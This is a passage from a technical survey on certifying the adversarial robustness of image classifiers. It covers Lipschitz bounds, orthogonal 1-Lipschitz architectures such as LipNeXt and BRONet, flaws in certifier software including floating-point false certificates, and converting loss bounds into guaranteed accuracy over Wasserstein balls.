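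All these networks are small compared with an image classifier. Fazlyab and colleagues note that LipSDP can handle a convolutional network rewritten as a fully connected one. But a single convolutional layer that produces 64 values at each of 32 × 32 positions then has 65,536 units, while the largest network in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests has 8,400 in total. The product of the layer norms remains the practical choice for large classifiers not designed with a Lipschitz constant in mind, and Syed and Hu call it arguably the most popular bound for that reason.

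### Errors in the unsafe direction

The product is an upper bound only if every factor is at least the true norm of its layer. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, because it measures how much the layer stretches one vector, which can't exceed the largest possible stretch. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early can therefore produce a false certificate. They recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and takes a root of the size of the result.

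A layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged has a norm of 2. Starting power iteration from the vector (1, 3) gives these estimates:

| Rounds completed | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.140 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.709 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.974 | 2.001 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only the Gram column is safe to use at every stage. Small errors multiply across layers. If power iteration underestimates the norm of each of 20 layers by 5%, the product is 36% of its true value, and the certified radii computed from it are 2.8 times too large. In practice the slack in the product may offset the error, but a proof can't rely on that.

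A search for steep slopes can underestimate the constant, just as it can underestimate the anchored slope. Scaman and Virmaux refine the product with SeqLip, which gives a valid upper bound when its inner maximisation is solved exactly. For AlexNet, they used a greedy search and kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, so their figure of 5.45 million is well below the product but is only an approximate bound.

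Semidefinite solvers work with finite precision, so their answers may slightly violate the condition that makes the bound valid. Xu and Sivaranjani check the condition at each layer after solving and switch to a different formula if the check fails. Their last resort is the closed-form version of their method, because it always satisfies the condition.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models, rely on a layer that has no global Lipschitz bound. This layer, standard dot-product attention, takes a list of vectors called tokens, which represent pieces of text or patches of an image. For each token, it computes a score against every token in the list by multiplying the two, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. Trained matrices transform the tokens before each step. Brau and colleagues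 attribute the lack of a Lipschitz constant to the product of two tokens, because the inputs determine the weights that then multiply those same inputs.

The effect appears in an example with three single-number tokens, q, t and −t, and trained matrices that all equal 1. When q is 0, all scores are zero, every weight is ⅓ and the output for the first token is 0. A small increase in q shifts weight from −t to t, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2t²)/3. The rate is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,700 for t = 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every t.

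If the tokens have bounded length, the slope is bounded too. This condition holds for images because pixel values lie in a fixed interval. Many transformers also normalise the tokens before each attention layer, which keeps them bounded whatever the input. The resulting bounds are large, however. For such transformers, Le and colleagues derive a bound in which the constant of each attention layer can grow with the square root of the number of tokens. Multiplying over the layers gives a factor of n^(H/2) for n tokens and H layers. With 196 image patches and 12 layers, that factor is about 6 × 10^13, excluding the constants that depend on the trained weights.

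Such a figure is only an upper bound, and the true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller. The normalisation layers add to the problem because their constants are large. Brau and colleagues describe replacements for dot-product attention that do have a Lipschitz constant, but they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### When the exact constant is too large

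Better algorithms can only bring the bound closer to the true constant, which for an ordinary network may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Brau and colleagues plot how the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image classifier, changes around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin is 10.2 at the picture and falls to 0 within an l2 distance of about 0.07, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

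The margin therefore falls at an average rate of 10.2/0.07, or about 146 per unit of distance, so it must fall at least that fast somewhere along the way. The margin can change at most √2 times as fast as the vector of scores, so the Lipschitz constant of the scores is at least 103. One picture is enough to prove this lower bound, because the constant is a maximum over all inputs.

The standard penalty for cross-entropy multiplies the scores' constant by √2 again, which gives at least 146. Take a budget of ρ = 36/255, or 0.141, the smallest l2 radius in common use for CIFAR-10. The penalty is then at least

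146 × 0.141 ≈ 20.6 nats,

where a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. A classifier that ignores the picture and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 nats. The guarantee for the ResNet-56 would thus allow an average loss about nine times that of uniform guessing, even if someone computed the scores' constant exactly and the network made no errors on the unaltered data.

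Part of this penalty may still be slack, since the loss can have a smaller Lipschitz constant than the scores suggest. Cross-entropy is nearly flat while the margin is large, and it rises from almost 0 to at least 0.69 as the picture reaches the decision boundary. That rise alone shows only that the loss's constant is at least 9.9, which would give a penalty of 1.4 nats. But the loss becomes almost as steep as the margin once the prediction is clearly wrong, so its constant is close to 146 if the margin keeps falling at the same rate beyond the boundary.

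No refinement of the bound can certify this picture at a radius of 0.141, because an adversary with that budget can move it twice the distance to the boundary. With a constant of 103, any other picture would need a margin of at least 20.6 to get a certificate from the global bound.

The same problem can arise with small networks. Syed and Hu's best bound for an MNIST network with 100 units per layer is 17.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the penalty at the same budget is 3.5 nats, again more than the loss from uniform guessing. In this case the true constant might be low enough for a useful guarantee, but this bound can't show that it is.

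Fazlyab and colleagues found significantly lower Lipschitz bounds for MNIST networks trained on adversarial inputs, or with a penalty for failing a robustness proof, than for ordinarily trained networks. In networks with one hidden layer of 50 units, training against larger input changes lowered the bound further but also reduced test accuracy.

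## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

For an ordinary trained network, the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute and often too large to be useful. Designers can avoid both problems by building the network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The network's constant is at most the product of the layer constants, so it is also at most 1, and the network's scores never change by more than the input does. This bound requires no solver, and designers can focus training on giving the correct class a large lead over the others.

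Setting the Lipschitz constant to 1 is a convention. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the constant and the margins by 10 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Robustness depends on the ratio of the margins to the constant.

### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of scores, where F has Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm. Let y be the predicted class and j any other class. The lead of y over j is the inner product of F(x) with a vector of length √2, which has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

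An adversary who changes the input by δ moves F(x) by at most L‖δ‖, so the lead changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖. Before the attack, the lead over every other class was at least the margin M. It therefore stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

The right side is the certified radius. The proof uses no Wasserstein duality, transport plan or probability distribution, so it does not depend on distributionally robust optimisation. It shares only the constant L with the Lipschitz bound. The certificate applies to one input at a time, so it protects against an adversary with a per-input budget.

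With L = 1, a certified radius of 36/255 (0.141) requires a margin of 0.20, and a radius of 108/255 requires 0.60. On one CIFAR-10 picture, the ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size at most 0.07 reduced it to zero. For the same picture, Brau and colleagues computed a certified radius of 0.24 for a 1-Lipschitz network, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

The factor √2 can sometimes be avoided. GloRo, a certification method developed by Leino and colleagues, bounds how fast the lead can change separately for each pair of classes. It multiplies the norms of all layers except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. If the two rows are similar, the lead changes more slowly than the general formula allows, so the certified radius is larger.

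### Making linear layers 1-Lipschitz

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the spectral norm of its weight matrix is at most 1. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the layer may then shrink vectors a great deal in most directions. If every layer halves the signal along some direction, 20 layers shrink it by a factor of about a million, and training gradients along that direction shrink just as much.

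Most designs therefore aim for orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and preserve the length of every vector. Orthogonality also removes the mismatch between layers that makes the product of norms such a loose bound for ordinary networks, because an orthogonal layer scales all directions equally.

Adding a penalty to the training loss can bring weight matrices close to orthogonality. The Parseval networks of Cisse and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is a step of a classical orthogonalisation algorithm. It replaces each singular value σ by σ(3 − σ²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. During training, the classification loss also changes the weights, so the result is only nearly orthogonal. If each of 20 layers has a norm of 1.01,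 the product of the norms is 1.22, and certificates that assume L = 1 may be false. A reliable certificate therefore still requires computing the norms after training.

Reparameterisation makes the constraint exact. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into an orthogonal weight matrix W. Trockman and Kolter use the Cayley transform:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ.

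Let θ have rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). Subtracting the transpose cancels the diagonal and gives A the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Then

- I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1),
- (I + A)⁻¹ has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8),
- W, their product, has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

The columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular, so W is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. Every 2-by-2 matrix θ gives a rotation, and the angle depends only on the difference between θ's two off-diagonal entries. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue. In two dimensions this excludes the half-turn and all reflections.

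*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses reflections instead. It sets W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. A single such layer can't represent a general rotation, but two in succession can. The formula needs no iterative approximation, and the small size of V saves time and memory.

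Some earlier layers can fail to be exactly orthogonal because of approximation error. Skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the matrix exponential of A, which is also orthogonal, but approximate it with finitely many terms of an infinite series. For the matrix A above, stopping after I + A + A²/2 gives a norm of 1.008. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, a layer based on an iterative matrix square root, can lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic when its parameters are badly conditioned. Certificates that assume such layers have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 have a gap in their proof.

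Making each small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. The Cayley and reflection methods therefore apply a Fourier transform to the image, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. They make each of these matrices orthogonal and then transform back.

### Residual layers and optimisation on the manifold

A residual layer adds its input to the result of its computation, which makes deep networks easier to train. If the computed part has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues avoids this by computing

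x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀ max(0, θx + b),

where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm. The slope matrix of this layer is I − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀDθ, where the diagonal matrix D again records which units are on. The matrix θᵀDθ is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖θ‖². The slope matrix therefore has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2max(0, x) = −|x|.

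A related design, the Sandwich layer, satisfies by construction the kind of condition that LipSDP checks after training.

The optimiser for LipNeXt, the network by Hu and colleagues, updates each orthogonal weight matrix W directly, rather than computing it from an unconstrained matrix. It moves W along the manifold of orthogonal matrices, the curved surface they form in the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step would take W off this surface, so the optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from it. It then multiplies W by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative). Because this exponential and W are both orthogonal, so is their product.

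Computing the matrix exponential exactly at every step would take too long. Training large models involves small steps, so Hu and colleagues keep only the first few terms of its power series, with fewer terms for smaller steps. In two dimensions, the largest step for which they stop at the squared term stretches lengths by about one part in five million. Ten thousand such steps would stretch them by about 0.2%, so at the end of each pass through the training data they reset W to the nearest orthogonal matrix.

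LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their layer therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, undoes the mixing, and then applies another orthogonal matrix and a nonlinear function. In their early designs, zero padding worked better than wrapping, possibly because it marked where the edges were. Wrapping worked better once they added a learned position signal to the input.

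### Activations that preserve length

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which loses part of the signal and of the gradient. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often prefer MaxMin, which groups the values in pairs and puts the larger of each pair first. This only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's norm.

LipNeXt takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Combined with rotations, this can reproduce MaxMin. Rotating a pair (a, b) gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second number and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller of a and b, which is the output of MaxMin. The absolute value is simpler to compute than MaxMin, and the orthogonal matrices around it can learn the rotations.

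### Losses that reward margin

A 1-Lipschitz network may have tiny margins, in which case its certified radii are valid but too small to be useful. Ordinary cross-entropy works badly on such small scores. If the correct class leads nine tied rivals by 0.34, the prediction has a certified radius of 0.24, but the loss is 2.0 nats, not far below the 2.3 nats of uniform guessing. Dividing the scores by a temperature of ¼ lowers the loss to 1.2 nats. It also multiplies the loss's Lipschitz constant L by 4, so the penalty ρL for a budget of ρ = 0.141 rises from 0.2 to 0.8 nats.

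For L = 1, the hinge loss max(0, √2·ε − M), where M is the true class's score minus the highest other score, targets the certificate directly because it is zero once the certified radius reaches ε. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset, typically √2·ε, from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy, so a low loss requires the true class to lead by more than the offset. GloRo has a similar effect by adding an extra class whose score is the highest rival score plus √2·Lε. The network certifies an input at radius ε exactly when this extra class does not have the highest score.

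Some losses keep rewarding larger margins on every example. Lai and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on examples that are already safe, and their logit annealing loss gives an example less weight as its margin grows. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss, 0.258 with cross-entropy, and 0.275 with cross-entropy plus a margin reward.

*Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) uses optimal transport to define a training objective, while the certificate still comes from the margin. For two classes, the method starts by looking for the 1-Lipschitz score with the largest gap between its average on the positive class and its average on the negative class. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the largest possible gap is the W1 distance between the two classes. The transport plan here moves one class onto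 the other, whereas in the Lipschitz bound it moves the training data onto the adversary's data.

Maximising the average gap can produce a poor classifier. For example, a line might have two positive examples at 0 and one at 3, and one negative example at 2 and two at 5. The 1-Lipschitz score with the largest average gap falls with slope −1 from 0 to 5, and its gap is 3. But it gives the negative example at 2 a higher score than the positive one at 3, so no threshold separates the classes. A score equal to the signed distance from boundaries at 1, 2.5 and 4 classifies all six examples correctly but has a gap of only 1.67. The method therefore adds a hinge loss, which penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

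### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for networks trained without synthetic images. AOL rescales the columns of an unconstrained matrix so that its norm is at most 1, and BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network built from reflection layers. The percentages for the three l2 radii are certified robust accuracies.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered pictures | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
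|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026), smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026), larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

No network is best at every radius. AOL has the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures and the highest at 108/255, and the larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting. They argue that as the network grows, it learns large margins on the training pictures that do not carry over to new ones.

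Adding pictures generated by a diffusion model to the training data reduces the problem. Trained this way, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. BRONet, also trained with generated pictures, reached 87.2% on unaltered pictures and 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the same radii. LipNeXt leads by 5.5 points on unaltered pictures, but only by about one point at the two larger radii.

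On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters, trained without generated data, classified 57.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had reached a certified accuracy of 37.6% without generated data and 40.7% with it. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a radius of 1, which classified 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4%. The corresponding figures for LiResNet, an earlier network, were 18.8% and 14.2%. A radius of 1 is still small for pictures of this size. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture, alters each value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

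Increasing network size improves certified robust accuracy on ImageNet. In experiments with 400 of its classes and a radius of 1, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and going to 128 layers added nothing more.

### Why accuracy falls

A standard CIFAR-10 network classifies about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, ten percentage points more than the best LipNeXt trained without generated data. For two classes, restricting a network to 1-Lipschitz functions need not reduce accuracy, because it excludes no decision boundary. The signed distance to any boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function, and its certified radius is the exact distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

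Architectures differ in which of these functions they can represent. Brau and colleagues report a theorem by Anil and colleagues that networks with GroupSort, a generalisation of MaxMin, can approximate every Lipschitz function when the weights are constrained in the l-infinity norm. Plain ReLU layers with constrained norms can't represent |x| while preserving the gradient's length. The residual layer above can, and Murari and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. Both results concern networks with a single output. Nobody seems to have settled whether they extend to networks that output a vector of scores, which a classifier with many classes needs.

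Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one 1-Lipschitz design on CIFAR-10 with two settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. The other gave 76.8% and 61.7%. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 passes over the training data without augmentation. It reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training pictures, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test pictures. These networks can fit their training data robustly, and they can generalise, but training does not yet achieve both at once.

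This evidence fits poorly with Lai and colleagues' argument for their loss, that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to achieve large margins everywhere. Their theorem bounds the training loss from below by the prediction error minus a term for the network's complexity. They bound that complexity only by the average norm of an input times L/τ, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. For CIFAR-10 images and the margins in question, this is far above 1, so the lower bound on the loss is negative and rules nothing out. The annealing loss may help for the reason they give, but the theorem does not establish this.

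Prach and Lampert blame a shortage of data. They construct a problem in which each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and one very small coordinate. The label is an arbitrary function of the large coordinates, but it can also be determined from the sign of the small one. An ordinary classifier uses the small coordinate and is always right. An adversary can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, and the number of examples this requires grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

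CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the pictures vary most, which left 2% of the variance. A standard network classified 85% of test pictures correctly from the remainder, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified robust accuracy of 9%.

In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training data added about five points of certified robust accuracy at 36/255. Generated images seem to help much less. In the experiments of Lai and colleagues, adding four million of them to the 50,000 real ones raised LiResNet's certified robust accuracy from 69.8% to 78.1%. The data doubled more than six times, so each doubling added about 1.3 points. Each doubling may add less as accuracy rises, or generated images may add less information than real ones.

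The proof, as well as the network, limits certified accuracy. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a dense CIFAR-10 network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. At a radius of 0.141, the certificate covered 46.1% of test images, and attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked, which suggests that the bound is loose for this network.

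### Errors in certifying software

A certification program can have flaws even when the theorem behind it is correct. For example, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the published GloRo certifier, as described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*.

One was a bug in computing the Lipschitz constant for layers with small weights. Halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves a ReLU network's scores unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to an ordinary MNIST network, until the certifier computed a constant that was far too small. The certifier then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

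The certifier also accepted, at every radius, any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input has zero margin. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient search. The remaining flaw was a rounding error that gave networks with tiny weights a Lipschitz constant of 0, and hence an unlimited certified radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. Their certifier computes with exact fractions and uses Gram iteration, because power iteration can underestimate a norm. It certified nearly as many images as the unverified program. On a dense MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76%. For a CIFAR-10 network, computing the norms took hours.

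The proof still assumed that the network computes with exact real numbers, but in practice networks round every result. Rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so a network in floating-point arithmetic has no useful Lipschitz constant at very small distances. Murray searched for false certificates from the verified program and found them for all three networks tested, in 32-bit arithmetic. Their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

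An adversary who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to compensate. In exact arithmetic the changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors outweigh small differences. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found false certificates for 24 of them. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

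Murray corrects for rounding error by bounding it over the whole ball around the input and requiring a margin that also covers it. Running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual error tightens this bound. The table shows certified robust accuracy for 32-bit networks.

| Data and radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
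| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Allowing for rounding barely lowers the MNIST figure but removes more than half of the CIFAR-10 figure before measurements. It eliminates no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic and all of them in 16-bit arithmetic.

Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's certifier handles dense ReLU networks far smaller than LipNeXt, and its rounding bound would be useless for any layer with 256 or more inputs if the network ran entirely in bfloat16. LipNeXt's layers have at least 1,024 channels.

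## Turning a bound on loss into a bound on accuracy

The penalty ρL is easy to compute for a 1-Lipschitz network, but it bounds the average cross-entropy, in nats, while the classifier's owner wants to know how many predictions an adversary can make wrong. A bound on cross-entropy implies a bound on errors, but usually a weak one. Applying the duality theorem directly to the error count gives a much tighter bound, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic for a network with certified radii.

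### From cross-entropy to errors

When a classifier is wrong, some other class scores at least as high as the true class. The true class then gets a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the average loss is at most B nats, the error rate is therefore at most B/0.69. A bound of 0.2 nats guarantees an accuracy of at least 71%, but once the bound reaches 0.69 nats it no longer guarantees any accuracy above zero. For the ResNet-56, the standard penalty alone was at least 20.6 nats, about 30 times that threshold.

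A tight bound on loss can give a loose bound on the error rate. In the earlier logistic example, the worst-case loss for a W1 budget of 0.1 was exactly 0.50, which limits the error rate to 72%. Every training input in that example has m = 1.05 and the weights have a dual norm of 2, so every input is 1.05/2 = 0.525 from the decision boundary. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can move at most 0.1/0.525 = 19% of the mass that far, so the true worst-case error rate is 19%. If the adversary can instead move each input by at most 0.1, the worst-case loss of 0.356 limits the error rate to 51%, although this adversary cannot cause any errors.

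The resulting bound on accuracy is loose because cross-entropy has no upper limit. An adversary can raise the average loss by making a few predictions extremely wrong, but each counts as only one error.

A classifier can also have a high loss without making many errors. Le and colleagues point out that with K classes, a correct answer can have a cross-entropy of almost log K, or 2.3 nats for ten classes. Suppose all the pictures in a dataset are cats. Classifier A gives every picture a score of 0.01 for "cat" and 0 for the nine other classes. Classifier B gives every picture 0.01 for "dog", 0 for "cat" and very low scores for the rest. A is always right, with a loss of 2.29 nats, and B is always wrong, with a loss of 0.70. Neither classifier uses the picture, so an adversary who changes the inputs can't change either loss, and B has the lower worst-case cross-entropy despite being always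 wrong.

Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are hard to rule out. Worst-case loss and worst-case error rate always rank classifiers the same way only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error count, plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and most other training losses fail this condition. For any of these losses and any positive budget, there is a dataset on which one classifier has a lower worst-case loss than another, but has a worst-case error rate close to 100% while the other's is zero.

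The proof allows any dataset and any scoring function, so it does not show how often reversals happen in practice. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the higher error rate under their attacks had the lower cross-entropy. Attack results are only lower bounds on the worst-case error and loss, so the true worst-case values could rank the networks differently.

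### Duality for the error count

The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the decision boundary. Strong duality still holds if ties between classes count as errors, because the loss then takes its higher value at the jump.

The dual requires the adversary's best net gain from each input when moving costs λ per unit of distance. An input that the classifier already gets wrong contributes 1 without moving. A correctly classified input at distance d from the nearest error can stay and contribute 0, or move to that error and contribute 1 − λd. No other destination is better. With d = 0 for inputs that are already wrong, the result is

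worst error rate over the W1 ball = minimum over λ > 0 of { λρ + average of max(0, 1 − λd) }.

The term max(0, 1 − λd) is a ramp loss. It is 1 at the decision boundary and falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 1/λ, the width of the ramp. Writing w for the width turns the formula into

minimum over w > 0 of { average ramp loss + ρ/w }.

The distance from an input to the nearest error changes by at most the distance the input moves, so the ramp loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/w. The expression in braces is therefore the Lipschitz bound applied to a ramp loss. This bound is loose for most losses of deep networks, but here the best width makes it tight, and the remaining difficulty is finding the distances.

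Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that for a finite dataset this minimum is the answer to a fractional knapsack problem. The solution is the strategy from the earlier examples of moving the inputs closest to the boundary first and splitting the last one if the budget runs out. The best width is the distance from the boundary to the last input moved.

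### Certified radii in place of distances

Finding the exact distance d from an input to the nearest error is generally intractable for a deep network. A certified radius r is never larger than d, so using r instead can only increase the ramp loss, and the result is still an upper bound on the worst error rate. Misclassified inputs have r = 0, however confident the network is.

The distances that attacks find are at least as large as d, so using them in the same formula gives a lower bound on the worst error rate. The attacks of Le and colleagues compute this bound when they have one candidate per picture. If both kinds of distance are measured in the same norm, the formula gives a range that contains the true worst error rate.

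Suppose a network gets one of ten test inputs wrong, and the other nine have certified radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Each input has a tenth of the mass, and the W1 budget is 0.05.

| Inputs | Mass moved | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Already wrong | 0% | 0 |
| Both at radius 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |
| One at radius 0.2 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Half of the other at radius 0.2 | 5% | 0.01 |

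The budget is used up, so the error rate is at most 10% + 35% = 45%. If each input can move by at most 0.05, no certified input's prediction can change, and the error rate stays at 10%.

The ramp loss with width 0.2 gives the same answer. The wrong input contributes 1, each of the two inputs at radius 0.1 contributes 0.5, and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is 0.20. Adding ρ/w = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 gives 45%. Other widths give valid but looser bounds.

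| Width | Average ramp loss | ρ/width | Bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

Widening the ramp makes it less steep, but more inputs then count as partly wrong. The bound changes little between widths of 0.2 and 0.4, so an owner can choose a width in that range in advance.

For a W2 budget, the same procedure works with squared radii and a squared budget. The two inputs at radius 0.1 then use 0.002 of the 0.0025 available, and the remainder can move an eighth of an input at radius 0.2, so the error rate is at most 31%.

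This calculation is sharper than the concave certificate described earlier. Chu calls a classifier distributionally robust at level δ if its error rate over the ball never exceeds δ, and gives a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for this property. If the radii in the example are the exact distances, the sufficient condition holds only for δ of at least 60% and the necessary condition fails only for δ below about 30%, so neither settles whether the classifier is robust at 45%.

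### Guaranteed accuracy of a large network

Hu and colleagues publish no accuracies over W1 or W2 balls for LipNeXt, but some can be calculated from their per-input figures. For the larger CIFAR-10 network trained without generated pictures, those figures are 85.0% on unaltered pictures and 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The difference between neighbouring figures is the share of pictures whose radius lies in that interval. Rounding each radius down to the lower end of its interval keeps the bound valid.

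| Share of test pictures | Radius after rounding down |
|---|---|
| 15.0% wrong, 11.8% right with a radius below 36/255 | 0 |
| 14.4% | 36/255 |
| 15.5% | 72/255 |
| 43.3% | 108/255 |

In units of 36/255, a W1 budget of 36/255 is 1. The 26.8% of pictures in the first row count as errors without using any of the budget. Moving the next 14.4% a distance of 1 uses 0.144, and moving the next 15.5% a distance of 2 uses 2 × 0.155 = 0.310. The remaining 0.546 is enough to move another 0.546/3 = 18.2% a distance of 3. The first three groups leave 43.3% of the pictures, so the guaranteed accuracy is 43.3% − 18.2% = 25.1%.

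For W2, the costs per unit of mass are 1, 4 and 9. Moving the two middle groups uses 0.144 + 0.620 = 0.764 of the budget of 1, and the remaining 0.236 moves 2.6% of the total mass, all from the last group. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 40.7%, compared with the published 73.2% against an adversary who can move each picture by at most 36/255.

So the same network at the same radius has a guaranteed accuracy of about 25%, 41% or 73%, depending on how the adversary can distribute the budget. All three are informative because they exceed the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten classes. They hold only if the published radii are valid, which depends on the rounding errors discussed in the previous section.

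Some of the loss comes from having only four published figures. If the radii below 108/255 were spread evenly within their intervals, the guarantees would be about 32% for W1 and 48% for W2. With the individual margins, which Hu and colleagues must have computed to obtain their accuracies, we could calculate the guarantees exactly instead of relying on this guess.

The same arithmetic for two other networks in their comparison shows that the choice of ball can change which network looks best.

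| Network | Per-input budget | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, larger | 73.2% | 40.7% | 25.1% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 71.2% | 42.0% | 25.4% |
| AOL | 64.0% | 42.0% | 23.1% |

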